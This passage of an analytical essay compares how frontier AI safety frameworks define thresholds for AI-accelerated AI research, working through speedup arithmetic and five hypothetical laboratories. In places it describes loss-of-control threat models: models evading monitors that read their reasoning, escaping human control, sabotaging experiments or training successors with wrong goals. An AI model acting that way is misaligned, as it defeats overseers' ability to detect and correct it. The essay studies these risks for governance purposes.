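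Other parts of the documents deal with autonomy more directly. In April 2026 Google combined its AI research levels with misalignment in a single risk domain and added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting it is running in. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both abilities that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Unlike the AI research levels, this one does not depend on the pace of research, so a model could reach either first.

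Anthropic comes closest to an autonomy test in its rules on reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models. The report must cover any unreleased model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated R&D, than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model used to run thousands of agents under close human direction would have to be covered only if Anthropic found that its risks were significantly greater.

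### Ability and result

A clause about ability can give warning before anyone uses the model, which matters if a thief might use it first. But the abilities in these clauses are very hard to test. To find out for certain whether models could replace its whole research staff, Anthropic would have to work without those researchers for months, which is impractical. Instead, it has to extrapolate from smaller tasks and from the opinions of staff, who may misjudge their own work.

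A clause about results avoids the extrapolation but triggers later. Whether it triggers also depends on how the company chooses to use its model. If two companies had equally capable models and one kept its model out of research, only the other company's progress would accelerate. That is the right result for measuring pace, because an unused model doesn't speed anything up. But anyone who stole the unused model would gain its full ability to accelerate research.

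Results are also hard to attribute to a single model. Researchers may use three generations of models in one week, together with older software and habits learned from earlier tools. Google's level applies to a model that people have used to accelerate AI development, and OpenAI's lagging indicator applies to a model that causes a generational improvement to happen faster. If several models each contributed a little, it is not obvious that any one of them has reached the threshold. Anthropic's conditions avoid this difficulty because the first refers to "our models" in the plural and the second describes the state of AI progress without mentioning a particular model.

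That difference could determine whether a threshold is met if a laboratory's pace doubles over two years through many small improvements in its tools and in how people use them. Anthropic could add these up, while Google would need to identify a model or treat the whole family as one. Google's remark about systems and workflows suggests it knows the model is only part of the cause, but Google still assigns the level to the model.

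### OpenAI's rewrite and its second framework

OpenAI may soon change its wording. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It was responding to the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities and to a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. It wanted a broader approach that would combine its safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

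Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates from 2023, and Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI rewrote the AI research levels more recently, in April 2025, but it still had them in mind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had first published the framework well before models approached their present level of capability, and it listed self-improvement among the capabilities concerned. Neither August announcement included new wording for the High or Critical level of self-improvement.

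On 1 September OpenAI was still using version 2's definition of Critical to assess Astra's cyber capabilities. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". If it adopts such a rule, it will need a safety argument for every one of those runs, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so the exact position of the High level would matter less.

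OpenAI also has a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The legal document has a lower bar for severe harm, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It places self-improvement under "loss of control", together with deception and other forms of misalignment, and sorts models into three tiers:

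- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks of several steps, but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations where a tester prompts it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model has about the same impact as a human expert carrying out complex, sustained work. It can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model is better than the most expert people at most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control.

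None of these tiers mentions the speed of AI progress. OpenAI calls them exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which implies that it considers the self-improvement part more settled. Yet the descriptions contain no measure of self-improvement, and they combine a model's skill with its autonomy and its ability to deceive. A laboratory could make research five times faster with models that never evaded a monitor, and those models would not fit the description of Tier 2. Someone who read only the legal document would learn little about human-directed acceleration at OpenAI, which the company covers in its voluntary framework instead.

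### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have paid less attention to pace. Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets a threshold for automated AI R&D that covers models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models, but it specifies no rate of progress. Microsoft's framework of the same month puts AI research under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, so its threshold is much closer to an autonomy test. Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons and has no threshold for AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025, which deals with malicious use and loss of control, has none either. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. Under those versions, a laboratory that made very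 fast progress under human direction would have had little reason to think it had crossed a threshold in any of the four frameworks.

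## How much faster must AI progress become before a threshold is crossed?

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, and OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. For overall progress to speed up that much, researchers' own work has to speed up far more, because better models also come from more computer chips, and faster research doesn't make the chips arrive sooner.

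### Three definitions in five months

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

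Under version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", rather than with the rate over a fixed past period. The new baseline is harder to estimate than a historical one, because nobody can observe it once researchers use AI every day.

In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic added the second baseline, its fastest extended rate, so that AI that only keeps progress at its old pace doesn't count. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could".

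### Doubling a rate that compounds

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that each year training compute triples and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year.

Progress can be counted in triplings. The baseline year has two, one from compute and one from algorithms, so a year at double the rate has four. If only one of those four comes from compute, the other three must come from algorithms, a gain of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold. Algorithmic progress must therefore run at three times its usual speed for the overall rate to double.

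OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, read in the same way, needs ten triplings a year. Compute supplies one and algorithms the other nine, so algorithmic progress has to run nine times as fast. (OpenAI defines its indicator by generations of models and doesn't mention effective compute, so this is only a translation.)

How much faster algorithms must improve depends on how much of the earlier pace of progress came from compute. If compute supplied a share *s* of that pace on a log scale and keeps growing as before, then speeding up total progress by a factor *k* requires algorithms to improve (*k* − *s*) / (1 − *s*) times as fast. Anthropic's example uses *s* = 0.5. In 2024, the company estimated yearly growth at 4.2-fold for compute and 8.4-fold for algorithms and later improvements together, which makes *s* about 0.4. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.7 times as fast for Anthropic's doubling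 and 7.7 times as fast for OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that a doubling requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

### From faster work to faster progress

Algorithms improve because researchers work on them, so the next question is how much more work a threefold speed-up takes. An invented laboratory gives a rough idea. It rests on four assumptions:

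- AI makes 60% of the research work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% as slow as before.
- All of the work is necessary, so researchers can't skip the slow part.
- Algorithmic progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to labour. This means that its speed rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour only doubles it, because the laboratory has no more chips for experiments than it had before.
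- Training compute still triples every year, and it accounted for half of the old pace.

AI cuts 60 of every 100 hours of research to 6 and leaves the other 40 unchanged, so work that used to take 100 hours now takes 46. The same staff therefore produce 100 / 46, or about 2.2 times, as much. Algorithmic progress scales with the square root of output, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory used to get two triplings a year, one from compute and one from algorithms. It now gets one from compute and about 1.5 from algorithms, for a total of about 2.5. Without intermediate rounding, total progress is about 1.24 times as fast as before.

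A laboratory where AI does most of the work at ten times the speed is thus about a quarter of the way to Anthropic's doubling. The picture changes slowly as AI speeds up more of the work, if the other assumptions stay the same:

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Labour | Algorithmic progress | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.24× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 1.9× | 1.44× |
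| 90% | 5.3× | 2.3× | 1.65× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 3.0× | 2.01× |

Progress doubles only when AI speeds up nearly all of the work. Even if AI improved enough to do the original 60% instantly, researchers would still spend 40 hours on the rest, and total progress would be only 1.29 times as fast.

The same calculations show why the ambiguity in version 3.0 mattered. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be 1.4 times as fast and total progress 1.2 times as fast. Doubling total progress would require AI to multiply labour by nine. A company that read the threshold as doubled productivity would therefore have crossed it long before one that read it as doubled total progress.

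They also limit how much of the work people can keep doing themselves. If choosing goals and approving experiments made up a tenth of the original work and never get faster, labour can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI is. That is just enough for Anthropic's doubling, which needs a ninefold rise. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up needs algorithms to run nine times as fast, which takes 81 times the labour. The part that people do at the old speed can then be at most 1/81 of the original work, a little over 1%. A laboratory could loosen the limit by hiring more people to approve experiments, or by letting one approval cover hundreds of them. But under these assumptions, close human direction is compatible with Anthropic's number and very hard to combine with OpenAI's.

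"Nine times the labour" is easy to misread as nine times the staff. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that could mean. On one straightforward reading, the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour that passed. In the invented laboratory, that would make total progress 1.5 times as fast. Cotra similarly compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days while the outside world lives through one. That is more than a team of ten for every researcher, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

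### Do chips hold research back?

Compute enters the calculation in two ways. A company uses some of its chips to train its main models, and this training compute triples every year in Anthropic's example. It uses other chips to run the experiments that researchers need to discover better algorithms. The elasticity of 0.5 is a guess about how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows researchers down.

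*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. With that labour exponent, AI would have to multiply labour by about 7.4, rather than nine, to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. With a labour exponent of 0.3, it would have to multiply labour by 39. The result is sensitive to the exponent, which nobody knows very precisely.

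With any of these exponents, enough labour can make up for missing chips. Some economists think that a lack of experiments would soon cap the gain, however much labour was added. If the cap were a doubling of algorithmic progress, total progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast. AI researchers of any ability could not then take a company over Anthropic's threshold unless it also bought more chips.

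The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the rest of the case.

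That is much faster than some experts had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The invented laboratory's 1.24 is in the middle of that range, so either AI at Anthropic had sped up much more than 60% of the work, or one of the other assumptions is too pessimistic.

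Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that strong views about compute bottlenecks are now ruled out, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks a chip shortage could slow progress later, and has always found a later bottleneck more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, in which case researchers can't discover them until their company has the chips to train larger models.

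The argument assumes that the extra speed came from labour, but Tadepalli gives a reason to doubt this. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments too, because more of either input makes the other more valuable. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If labour and experimental compute rose together at Anthropic, its record shows little about what labour could do alone.

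Whichever of them is right about the cause, extra chips make the threshold easier to reach. Suppose the invented laboratory increases its experimental compute as much as AI increases its labour. Tripling both would triple the speed of algorithmic progress. AI would have to make only about 74% of the work ten times faster, rather than the earlier 99%. A company that could afford the chips could therefore double its pace of AI progress while people still did about a quarter of the work by hand.

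A fast pace is also harder to sustain than to reach. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and at a faster pace they run out of them sooner. Suppose that at the old pace a company had to double its research effort every year to keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. At three times the pace, it has to double that effort every four months, and it can't hire that fast. AI has to supply the difference, so its contribution must keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold gain in labour, up from a four- to ninefold gain when the acceleration began. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

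### How much of the doubling has to come from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives about the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.

This exposes a problem in Anthropic's wording, which requires progress to be double both its historical rate and the rate it would have without AI. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be and AI has sped it up 1.7 times, then it would be nearly 1.2 times its old speed even without AI. Taken literally, a company in this position has not crossed the threshold, because AI has not doubled its rate of progress.

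But Anthropic also asks whether the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. That question would be pointless if progress had to be double the rate without AI, because automation would then explain all of the doubling. The clause makes more sense if "the rate we'd expect" means a forecast from earlier trends that doesn't account for other changes since. Cotra seems to read the policy this way, and judged from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On this reading, even Tadepalli's share of somewhat less than half might be "substantial", since the policy gives no minimum.

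### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

A numerical example illustrates the July ruling. Suppose a chip shortage slows compute growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, while AI helps researchers raise the yearly gain from algorithms from 3-fold to 6-fold. Effective compute grows 9-fold a year both before (3 × 3) and after (1.5 × 6), so anyone tracking only the total would miss the faster algorithmic progress.

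The laboratory fails Anthropic's test here even without the July ruling. If algorithms would have improved by their usual 3-fold without AI, total growth would have been 4.5-fold. The laboratory's 9-fold growth is only about 1.5 times as fast on a log scale.

Suppose that good ideas are running out as well, and that without AI the gain from algorithms would have fallen to 2-fold. The total without AI would then have been 1.5 × 2 = 3-fold, and 9-fold growth is exactly twice as fast. The company would have met version 3.1's requirement for double the expected rate, but it does not cross the threshold in version 3.4.

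The pace could still rise quickly afterwards. If the chip shortage ended and compute went back to tripling each year, 6-fold annual gains from algorithms would bring total growth to 18-fold a year, about 1.3 times the old pace, even if the AI itself did not improve.

### Which past counts?

Progress had sped up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability. Two straight lines fit three of them best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

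*METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons used to double every seven months, or grow a little over 3-fold a year. Among models from 2024 and 2025, they doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly 10-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a log scale. The tests cover only coding, but progress on Epoch AI's broader index also sped up about twofold in early 2024.

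Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, which was fairly slow. Version 3.4 uses the fastest extended progress made without significant AI help. If Anthropic includes the early reasoning models in that record, the baseline is two to three times the pace before them, and the threshold, at twice the baseline, is four to six times that earlier pace. If it decides that AI was already contributing significantly by then, the older, slower trend becomes the baseline and the threshold drops by more than half. The definition doesn't specify when AI's contribution became significant.

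Smaller choices also affect the result. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier models were better than their scores, the measured acceleration is too high.

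The exact position of the threshold has limited meaning when the estimates are so uncertain. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unpublished August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is only 0.03 below the threshold of 2, while the uncertainty interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### The cost of waiting for proof

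The "three model generations" in Anthropic's definition apply to the baseline, so that one unusually good release can't set a bar that later progress could never double. Anthropic doesn't require the new pace to last three generations as well. But a single release is weak evidence of a trend, and anyone relying on observation alone would want to see several.

Suppose a generation of models took six months at the old pace and takes three at the new one. Three generations then take nine months instead of eighteen. By the time the company has proof of the faster pace, everyone preparing for more capable models has lost nine months of preparation time.

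There is also a lag before the first of those releases, because the research behind a model is done months before its benchmark scores appear. Zinner notes that Anthropic's share offering documents described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". On 2 November 2026 the company added that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but it was published sixteen weeks after that date, on 5 November. If the pace had doubled, those weeks would contain thirty-two weeks of progress at the old rate.

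Anthropic can avoid much of this delay because its policy lets it act on progress it expects. It did so on 10 November, when it determined that it had met the threshold based on future models and its overall rate of progress. This means outsiders have to trust a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### Is OpenAI's Critical level too late?

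OpenAI's lagging indicator has no such option, because the fivefold pace must already have lasted for several months. In May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that about three years of progress could accumulate before the indicator is met. It takes "several" to mean six months and assumes that progress speeds up to five times its old rate and stays there.

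The estimate is reasonable, but it depends heavily on those assumptions. Six months at five times the 2024 pace contain 30 months of progress, so the other six of the estimated 36 must come from the build-up. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over half a year, the build-up would add 18 months, for a total of four years. If "several" means three months, the period at full speed contains only 15 months of progress. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, so six months at full speed put AI 24 months ahead of where it would have been, and three months put it 12 months ahead. Even 12 months is a lot of extra progress to allow before reaching a level at which OpenAI says it would halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

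OpenAI could reply that its leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should be met first. The arithmetic supports this, since on the earlier assumptions a fivefold speed-up takes about 81 times the labour, and it is hard to see how a company would get that from AI that was still worse than its best researchers. The post dismisses the leading indicator, partly because a model that outperforms the best human researchers leaves little time to act, and partly because OpenAI describes no test for one. The lack of a test is the more serious problem, because the later indicator can serve as a backstop if the leading one works, but OpenAI has no agreed way to tell when the leading one is met.

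The post's argument is strongest for speedups between the two companies' thresholds. A company that made progress two, three or four times as fast as in 2024 would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, measured against a 2024 baseline, but would not have met OpenAI's lagging indicator. It would probably have reached OpenAI's High level long before, but that level doesn't specify a numerical pace, so even a fourfold speedup at OpenAI would not trigger any clause about speed.

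The post's objection that a fivefold speed-up can't be measured is less convincing. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration lasting a few months might be lost in the uncertainty. That may be true over so short a period, but a fivefold change is much easier to detect than a twofold one, so the objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the post considers better. A developer that wants an early warning has to accept a threshold within the range of measurement error, and will sometimes act on an acceleration that hasn't happened.

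The post proposes a limit on ability, which avoids the need to measure pace. Developers would halt once a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would do the testing. At the trend of May 2026, with time horizons doubling every three and a half months, models would reach that limit in roughly two years by the post's estimate. If progress became twice as fast, they would reach it in one year.

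## Do the thresholds catch acceleration that humans direct?

The thresholds catch acceleration that humans direct when it is large. If AI tools double a laboratory's pace of progress while people approve every step, the laboratory probably crosses Anthropic's threshold and reaches Google's lower level and OpenAI's High level, even though an autonomy test would not flag it. If progress speeds up by only a quarter, the laboratory probably reaches OpenAI's High level and may not reach any other threshold.

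Five imaginary laboratories show where the lines fall:

1. People approve every step, and AI tools have doubled the pace of progress.
2. People approve every step, and AI tools have made progress a quarter faster.
3. People approve every step. AI tools help them find better algorithms sooner, but computing power grows more slowly than it used to, so overall progress is no faster than before.
4. AI runs the whole research process alone, at the pace that people used to manage.
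5. The company has a model that could replace its research staff, but nobody has used it for research.

The models in the first three laboratories choose poor experiments when left alone, so they could not do the research without people. A laboratory fails the autonomy test if its research actually runs without human direction or approval. Quotation marks in the table mark an undefined word that a verdict depends on.

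| Laboratory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People approve; progress doubles | Crossed (acceleration), if more acceleration is "likely" | High reached, Critical not reached | Acceleration level reached | Passed |
| 2. People approve; progress is a quarter faster | Not crossed | High probably reached ("every", "impact") | Unclear ("substantially") | Passed |
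| 3. People approve; AI offsets slower compute growth | Not crossed | High probably reached ("every", "impact") | Not reached, unless "AI progress" means algorithms alone | Passed |
| 4. AI works alone; pace unchanged | Crossed (substitution), if AI costs at most five times as much as the staff | High probably reached ("impact"), Critical unclear ("superhuman") | Automation level reached, if costs are about equal | Failed |
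| 5. Model could replace staff; nobody uses it | Crossed (substitution), on the same cost condition | High probably reached ("impact"), Critical unclear ("superhuman") | Automation level reached, if costs are about equal | Passed |

### Doubled progress under human approval

Anthropic's acceleration condition is based on the rate of progress and its cause. It does not specify who must approve experiments, so a laboratory can meet it even if a human approves every one.

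The cause matters because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. A laboratory that doubled its pace through a new training method would meet Anthropic's condition only if AI had plausibly done much of the work to develop that method.

Human approval still matters indirectly, because Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If people approve experiments no faster than before, their approvals eventually limit the pace of research, so the company could reach Anthropic's number and then stop accelerating. Read literally, the policy wouldn't count this as dramatic acceleration.

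In 2026, Anthropic resembled the first laboratory, though with looser supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, based on eleven weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the subject of Anthropic's last requirement. But according to Globaia's summary, AI could not make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Testing only for autonomy in those parts would therefore have revealed little cause for concern.

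Google's lower level applies more simply. People have used the model, and it would be hard to argue that a doubling isn't substantial.

The doubled laboratory is also well past OpenAI's High level. That level is equivalent to giving every researcher one good engineer, which roughly doubles the number of people at work, whereas doubling overall progress took nine times the labour on the earlier assumptions. The only doubt is whether AI helped every researcher, since it might have helped some a great deal and others hardly at all. The laboratory is far from Critical, which requires either a fivefold speed-up or a superhuman research agent.

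### When progress is only a quarter faster

In the invented laboratory, AI made the staff 2.2 times as productive, which sped up progress by about a quarter. That productivity gain is close to what one capable assistant per researcher might achieve, so OpenAI's High level probably applies. Anthropic's threshold doesn't apply unless the company already expects its next models to double the pace.

That expectation depends on how much more productive the laboratory's staff must become to double overall progress, and estimates differ greatly. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing in spring 2026, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this and guessed that about fivefold would be enough, if the gain meant that each person worked that much faster. With staff already 2.2 times as productive, the laboratory would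 need another eighteenfold gain on Anthropic's estimate, but little more than a further doubling on Redwood Research's. If Redwood Research is right, the laboratory might go from a speed-up that no acceleration clause clearly covers to one that crosses Anthropic's threshold within a model generation or two.

Whether a 25% speedup meets Google's threshold depends entirely on how "substantially" is read. The speedup is large if it lasts, since a company would make five years of progress in four, but it's small compared with the tripling of algorithmic progress that Google gave as an example in 2024. The reading matters because Google deems a model that has reached none of its capability levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

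A numerical threshold would make it clear when the line had been crossed, but it might be a poor measure of the risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One of them said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the underlying risk. Google's threshold avoids that problem by using an adverb instead of a number, which leaves Google to decide whether the threshold has been met.

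### When AI only makes up for slower compute growth

The third laboratory may depend on AI more than the second does. In the earlier chip-shortage example, AI helped researchers raise the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to sixfold. On the same assumptions, that requires staff to be about 2.7 times as productive. OpenAI's High level depends on how much help researchers get, not on how fast AI improves, so it applies here at least as clearly as in the second laboratory.

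Anthropic deliberately excluded this situation in July by requiring progress to be double its fastest past rate. Google's wording also seems to exclude it. The plain meaning of "AI progress" includes everything that makes AI better, and that overall progress has not accelerated "from historical rates". The phrase could also mean only algorithmic progress, which has sped up by about 60% here, but that reading relies on a 2024 example that Google has since dropped.

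### Research without people

Models have already replaced the researchers at the fourth laboratory, so the only open question is cost. If the models cost three times as much as the staff did, the company meets Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's.

The heading of OpenAI's Critical level, "fully automated AI R&D", describes this laboratory exactly. But OpenAI defines the level by two indicators, and a system that only matches the pace and quality of the people it replaced is neither superhuman nor five times as fast. On a literal reading, a laboratory with no human researchers could be below Critical. As with the fivefold speed-up, whether it reaches the level depends on whether the indicators define Critical or are only evidence of it.

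This is the only one of the five laboratories that fails the autonomy test. Its pace of research has not changed, but the failure is still informative because nobody is in a position to notice if the system sabotages an experiment or trains a successor with the wrong goals. The company can also expand its research by buying chips instead of finding and training more scientists, so the pace may increase. An acceleration clause would not apply until the pace changed or, at Anthropic, until the company expected it to change.

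### A capable model that nobody uses

In the fifth case, where the model is unused, whether a threshold applies depends on its wording. Anthropic asks whether its models "would be able to" replace its research staff, and Google's higher level covers a model that "can" automate a team's work, so both apply. OpenAI's High level probably applies too, if "impact" means what the model would do for researchers who used it. Google's lower level does not apply, because it covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate research.

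An autonomy test that looked at how the laboratory does its research would detect no autonomy, because people still do all the research. A test of how well the model works alone would detect it, so anyone proposing an autonomy test has to specify which of the two they mean.

The gap is larger for a weaker model that nobody has used yet. Suppose a new model could double a laboratory's pace if people directed it, but couldn't replace any team. Neither of Google's levels would apply before people used it, because it would not yet have accelerated any research and couldn't automate a team's work. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could act on the effects it expected once staff adopted the model.

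### How early each type of clause applies

The acceleration clauses cover human-directed progress because they mostly don't specify who makes the decisions. But they tend to apply late, except where Anthropic is willing to act on a forecast.

A substitution clause can apply as soon as a model finishes training, but few models will qualify until research is almost completely automated. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The first laboratory's pace, for example, has doubled even though its models can't replace its researchers.

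Only OpenAI's assistance clause clearly covers modest acceleration of research that humans direct. It covers this because its definition doesn't mention the pace of progress, so it also covers a laboratory where better tools have made no difference that an outsider would notice. Meeting the threshold is therefore a reasonable point to begin preparing, but a poor indicator of danger.

### The argument that people limit the danger

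Missing the second and third laboratories may be acceptable. In the earlier example, a company needed nine months to build filters against biological weapons, and dangerous models were eighteen months away. If progress is a quarter faster, those models arrive after about fourteen months, and the filters are still ready five months early. If progress doubles, the models arrive after nine months, so a threshold set at a doubling would leave the company just enough time, with no margin. A company that needed fifteen months for its filters would be late even if progress were only a quarter faster.

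In the third laboratory nobody loses any time, and Anthropic excluded that case for much the same reason. Giansiracusa, one of the critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, went further. He saw no cause for concern in the growing share of code that AI writes and took it as a sign that the technology is helpful. METR's later measurements weaken that view as applied to Anthropic, but it still fairly describes a laboratory whose progress is only slightly faster.

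Human direction also gives a laboratory a form of control that speed figures don't measure. A person who approves each experiment can refuse one, ask why a result looks odd, or stop the work. A model that tried to sabotage its successor would have to get past that person many times. The Beijing statement on AI safety relies on this idea when it forbids AI to improve itself without human approval and assistance. OpenAI has adopted a version of it as a goal. Its September 2026 *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's priorities. Neither document claims that supervised acceleration is safe enough to ignore, so neither goes as far as the argument for accepting the missed cases.

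People can work at a greater distance from the details without losing control. Chan and colleagues compare AI oversight tools to modern programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could with the low-level instructions of early computers, and the software still does roughly what they intended. Automated checks can help too. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its chatbot site and found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached users.

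METR's judgement of Anthropic's models of 15 July gives this side some further support. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the AI research threshold. So a laboratory could double its pace without immediate danger. However, this does not show that human approval kept the risks low, and a threshold designed as an early warning ought to apply while the risk is still low.

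### What human direction does not prevent

Control over the AI is only one of the concerns behind these thresholds. If a laboratory's research pace doubles, governments and safety teams have half as much time to respond, even if humans still approve the experiments. Anthropic made a similar point about its own work in *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that even if its models never became good at choosing research directions, its evidence would still imply "compounding acceleration", because each person would be steering far more work.

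Research can count as human-directed even when people direct very little of it. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the performance gap was closed between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, though the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Such a project would not count as human-directed if people had to approve each step, but it would if they only had to set the goals.

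People in charge can also be the source of the danger. In one future that Anthropic describes, which is close to the doubled laboratory, AI does most of the development work while people set the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks that a company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more, and that others could use this productivity for mass surveillance or for influence operations tailored to each target. Anthropic worries more about this future than about one in which progress stalls, because this future would leave less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues warn that if research needs far fewer people, a handful of them could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities.

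Anthropic's policy recommends that developers who cross the AI research threshold guard against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. This suggests that Anthropic does not consider human direction enough to make fast research safe.

### Can reviewers keep up?

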